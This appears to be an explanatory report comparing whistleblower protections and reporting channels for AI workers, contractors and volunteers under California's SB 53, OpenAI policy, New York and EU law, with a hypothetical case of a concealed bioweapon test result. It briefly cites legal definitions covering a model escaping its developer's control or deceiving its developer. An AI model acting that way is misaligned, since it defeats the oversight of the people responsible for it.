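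## Company and government channels for AI whistleblowers, and whether volunteers may use them

A volunteer project can keep a whistleblower's name secret, but it can't stop an AI company from firing that person. Only the law or the company's own policy can protect against retaliation, and most such rules were designed for employees. Contractors, outside evaluators and unpaid contributors can see the same problems but often have much less protection.

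### What California's SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. There are probably more now.

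The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee can report two things:

- A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.
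- A breach of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to look into the problem. An older California law protects other employees who report a violation of any law, including SB 53. Neither law protects them if they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve a violation.

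An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps employees, because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

### Anonymous reports inside a large company

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company, and must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

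The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify whoever made a report. If only covered employees can use the channel, an anonymous report may have few possible authors. In a company with 15 covered employees, three of whom worked on a particular model, an anonymous report with details about that model has three likely authors. Opening the channel to all staff would help only if more people knew those details.

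The law also requires just good faith to use the internal channel, but protects employees from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no legal protection from retaliation.

### Who and what SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee. The law does not protect outside evaluators either, even if they help a government investigation. An unpaid contributor is even less like an employee than a contractor or an outside evaluator.

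The threshold for catastrophic risk is also very high. Taken literally, it excludes a danger to 49 people, as well as a series of smaller incidents that together kill hundreds. Few employees could estimate such numbers with confidence before an accident. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 11 minutes. The risk of a lawsuit from the employee is also a deterrent, since it could cost the company much more, but a dismissed employee may not have the time or money to sue.

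SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to the press or the public, even in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI also found no confidentiality requirement for reports to the state, but one does apply to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which covered employees may use. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, officials must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review. The section doesn't cover what happens after that. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies.

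### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers more people and more problems than SB 53. It applies to employees, interns, the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". That clearly includes contractors and probably includes an evaluator hired by OpenAI. It is less clear whether a volunteer who improves the company's open-source code counts as "providing services".

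The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns. It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, and employees don't have to estimate how many people could die before reporting one. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks.

Reporters can use an anonymous Integrity Line, which lets the compliance team reply without learning who they are. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would reveal an anonymous reporter, but the content of a report can still identify its author.

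What happens next depends on how the company classifies the report.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, breaking AI safety law, or intentionally breaking AI safety policy | Weak safeguards, unsafe model behaviour |
| First reply | Within two business days, as an aim | No stated deadline |
| What the company does | Investigates and decides whether someone broke a law or policy | Checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
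| Later contact | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | A message when the review ends |

Under OpenAI's policy, a review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. This is reasonable because experts can honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough. But a manager who hides a bad test result may have broken the law, which calls for an investigation. A reporter who suspects a violation should name the law or policy concerned, so that the report doesn't get only the lighter review. The policy doesn't mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for covered employees' reports about catastrophic risks.

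### What a good score measures

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies. The table gives five of the scores, each out of 10.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
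| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Alibaba scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The leading companies scored well for offering ways to report but badly for explaining what they would do with a report. All eight got zero for measuring results, such as how many people had reported or suffered retaliation. Companies may have received some of these zeros only because they hadn't published the information.

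OpenAI's January policy came out too late for this assessment and would probably improve its score. For example, it sets deadlines for replying to misconduct reports, and the institute had given every company zero for prompt acknowledgement. OpenAI scored 3 out of 10 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic and Google each scored 10. The institute's standard includes former employees, shareholders, suppliers and job applicants, whom OpenAI's new policy mentions only in an appendix for the European Union.

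These scores describe written policies, so a company could score well and still punish reporters.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe the case as part of a pattern, but acknowledge that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation.

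OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, two days after its president signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this and say they don't believe any of their contacts with outsiders went beyond their jobs.

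*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Tomek Korbak had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni said he was told he had lost the company's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

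Koch helped write both articles and works on protections for AI whistleblowers, so neither is a neutral account. The public statements don't show what information the three researchers shared or whether they had permission, but they do show how risky it can be for an employee to talk to an outside evaluator. SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report. OpenAI's policy allows reports to government authorities without notice, but treats unauthorised disclosure to other third parties as misconduct. Employees who work with evaluators are therefore safer with written permission that specifies what they may share, because without it they and the company can later disagree about what the job allowed.

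### New York's anonymous portal

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) says that employees "and others with information", apparently including volunteers, can use the office's whistleblower portal without giving their names.

The portal seems to be the one the office opened in 2019. At that time, Lowenstein Sandler (2019) reported that users had to download Tor, software that hides a person's internet address. Each user received a code for continuing the conversation, so investigators could ask questions without learning who had written. This leaves the office with no name to disclose, but people who report this way can't easily use its records to prove that they did, so they should keep the code.

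The attorney general can sue companies over fraud, hacking, privacy violations and poor data security. From 1 January 2027, the office can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly. In *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026), the attorney general announced a new unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency. The unit should help the office judge reports about a model's abilities, which would be difficult without technical staff.

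If an employer works out who used an anonymous portal, that person has to rely on state employment law for protection. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's law is broader than California's, covering contractors and reports of danger to even one person.

### Europe's tool and the directive behind it

The European AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened its own channel in November 2025. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also promises strict confidentiality. The office can investigate a suspected breach and require the company to correct it.

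The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is only for people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of certain AI systems. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples, but not volunteers.

Protection from retaliation comes from a separate law, the EU Whistleblower Directive. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) says that from 2 August 2026 the directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* explains that people who reported an AI problem before then might have had protection if the problem also broke EU rules on consumer protection, data privacy or product safety.

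The directive's protection isn't limited to particular articles of the AI Act, but a company can't breach a duty that hasn't taken effect. Duties under the Act start on different dates, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act. Anyone planning to report should check that the relevant duty already applies.

The directive protects a much broader group of people than SB 53 does. OpenAI's EU appendix lists contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, former employees, job applicants and volunteers among those covered. The directive has no threshold of 50 victims, and it protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or the authorities ignored a report. But the reporter must have learned of the breach in a work-related context. A person who volunteers for a company under its direction probably meets this requirement, while someone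 who downloads the company's model and tests it at home probably doesn't.

### Legal help, and a federal bill still in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports people inside AI companies, can't investigate a company or order it to do anything. It helps insiders find free legal advice and recommends speaking to a lawyer before contacting the AI Office. A lawyer has a duty of confidentiality, but an insider should ask who else reads the first message and how long AIWI keeps it. That message should not name the company or include any documents.

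The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Congress had not enacted either version as of 20 August.

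The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct, so they offered little help to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

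Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove the bill's phrase protecting reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Under that wording, an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response as its defence.

They also warn that the bill covers employees and independent contractors but not the staff of outside evaluators. These staff may learn that a company has misreported their results, but they work for the evaluator and often have no contract with the company. A 2002 law on corporate fraud had a similar gap. The US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

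Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access, under a written agreement, to a private AI system or to safety information about it. That would include an unpaid tester who signed such an agreement, but not a volunteer who signed nothing.

| Person | California law | EU directive, for AI Act breaches | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for critical safety risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
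| Other employee | Only for reports of illegal conduct | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluator's staff | No | Probably, if the evaluator is a contractor or supplier | No |
| Unpaid contributor | No | Yes, if they volunteer for the company | No |

### A volunteer finds a hidden test result

In a hypothetical case, a large California developer releases an open-weight model. An unpaid contributor who helps maintain the company's public testing code finds a results file in an old version of the code. The file shows that the model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon. In its published safety summary, the company says it found no such ability in its tests.

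This could be a serious breach of SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the file might come from a faulty test or an earlier version of the model, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The volunteer should describe what she found and let investigators decide whether the company lied. If the developer had used less computing power than SB 53's threshold, none of these duties would apply.

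A volunteer can use more channels than the table of legal protections suggests, because some accept reports from people the law doesn't protect.

| Channel | Can she use it? | Who learns her name? | What can the recipient do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own hotline | Depends on its policy | Nobody, if it is truly anonymous | Correct the summary, or hide the evidence |
| California attorney general's hotline | Yes | Officials, if she gives it | Refer the case or sue the company |
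| California's emergency services office | Yes, but only for critical safety incidents | Officials, if she gives it | Review the report, but not force the company to change |
| New York attorney general's portal | Yes | Nobody | Investigate and sue under New York law |
| EU whistleblower tool | Only if she is professionally connected to the company | Nobody, if she chooses | Investigate breaches of the AI Act |
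| EU complaint tool | Not for this problem | The AI Office | Nothing in this case |

The California attorney general's hotline looks like the best choice. It takes calls from anyone with information about a possible violation, and only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties for misleading statements. The state's emergency services office also accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a hidden test result doesn't count as one unless it has led to harm or involves a model deceiving its developer outside a test. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

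A volunteer in Europe might not be able to use any of three channels to report a breach involving a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to everyone, but it requires a name and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. The anonymous whistleblower tool covers these models but requires a professional connection. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a third channel, for companies and others that build products on someone else's model. A volunteer who had built such a product could use it, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* also requires complainants to identify themselves.

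None of the American channels would protect her if the company found out she had used one. She has no job there to lose, but the company could remove her access to the project, exclude her from events or warn other employers about her. Staying anonymous is therefore more important for her than for an employee who can sue.

Her anonymity depends on how she found the file. If it is in the public history of the code, thousands of people could have seen it. If the company shared it privately with six outside contributors, an anonymous report would leave only those six and the company's staff as suspects. Before reporting, she should save a dated copy of anything public, because the company may delete it. She should avoid opening private files to look for more.

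Because the model is open, investigators can download it and repeat the whistleblower's test without relying on her word. That gives her an advantage over someone reporting on a private model, who may have to supply internal documents that only a few people could have copied. She shouldn't publish the test questions, because they might help someone misuse the model.

She should also report the danger and the concealment separately, because an investigation into a misleading statement could take months and people can already download the model. She could warn the services that host the model about its dangerous ability without mentioning the hidden file. Warning them would speed up the response but might alert the company, so she should contact the attorney general first, ideally after getting legal advice.

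There is little evidence yet that any of these channels leads to safer models. Under SB 53, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The summaries should show whether insiders use the law, but they don't have to include reports from volunteers.

Companies could protect volunteers without waiting for lawmakers. A company that accepts unpaid work on its code could extend its whistleblowing policy to all contributors and promise not to remove anyone's access for a good-faith report. Someone outside the project would also need to review complaints about lost access, since the maintainers who can remove a volunteer may be company employees.
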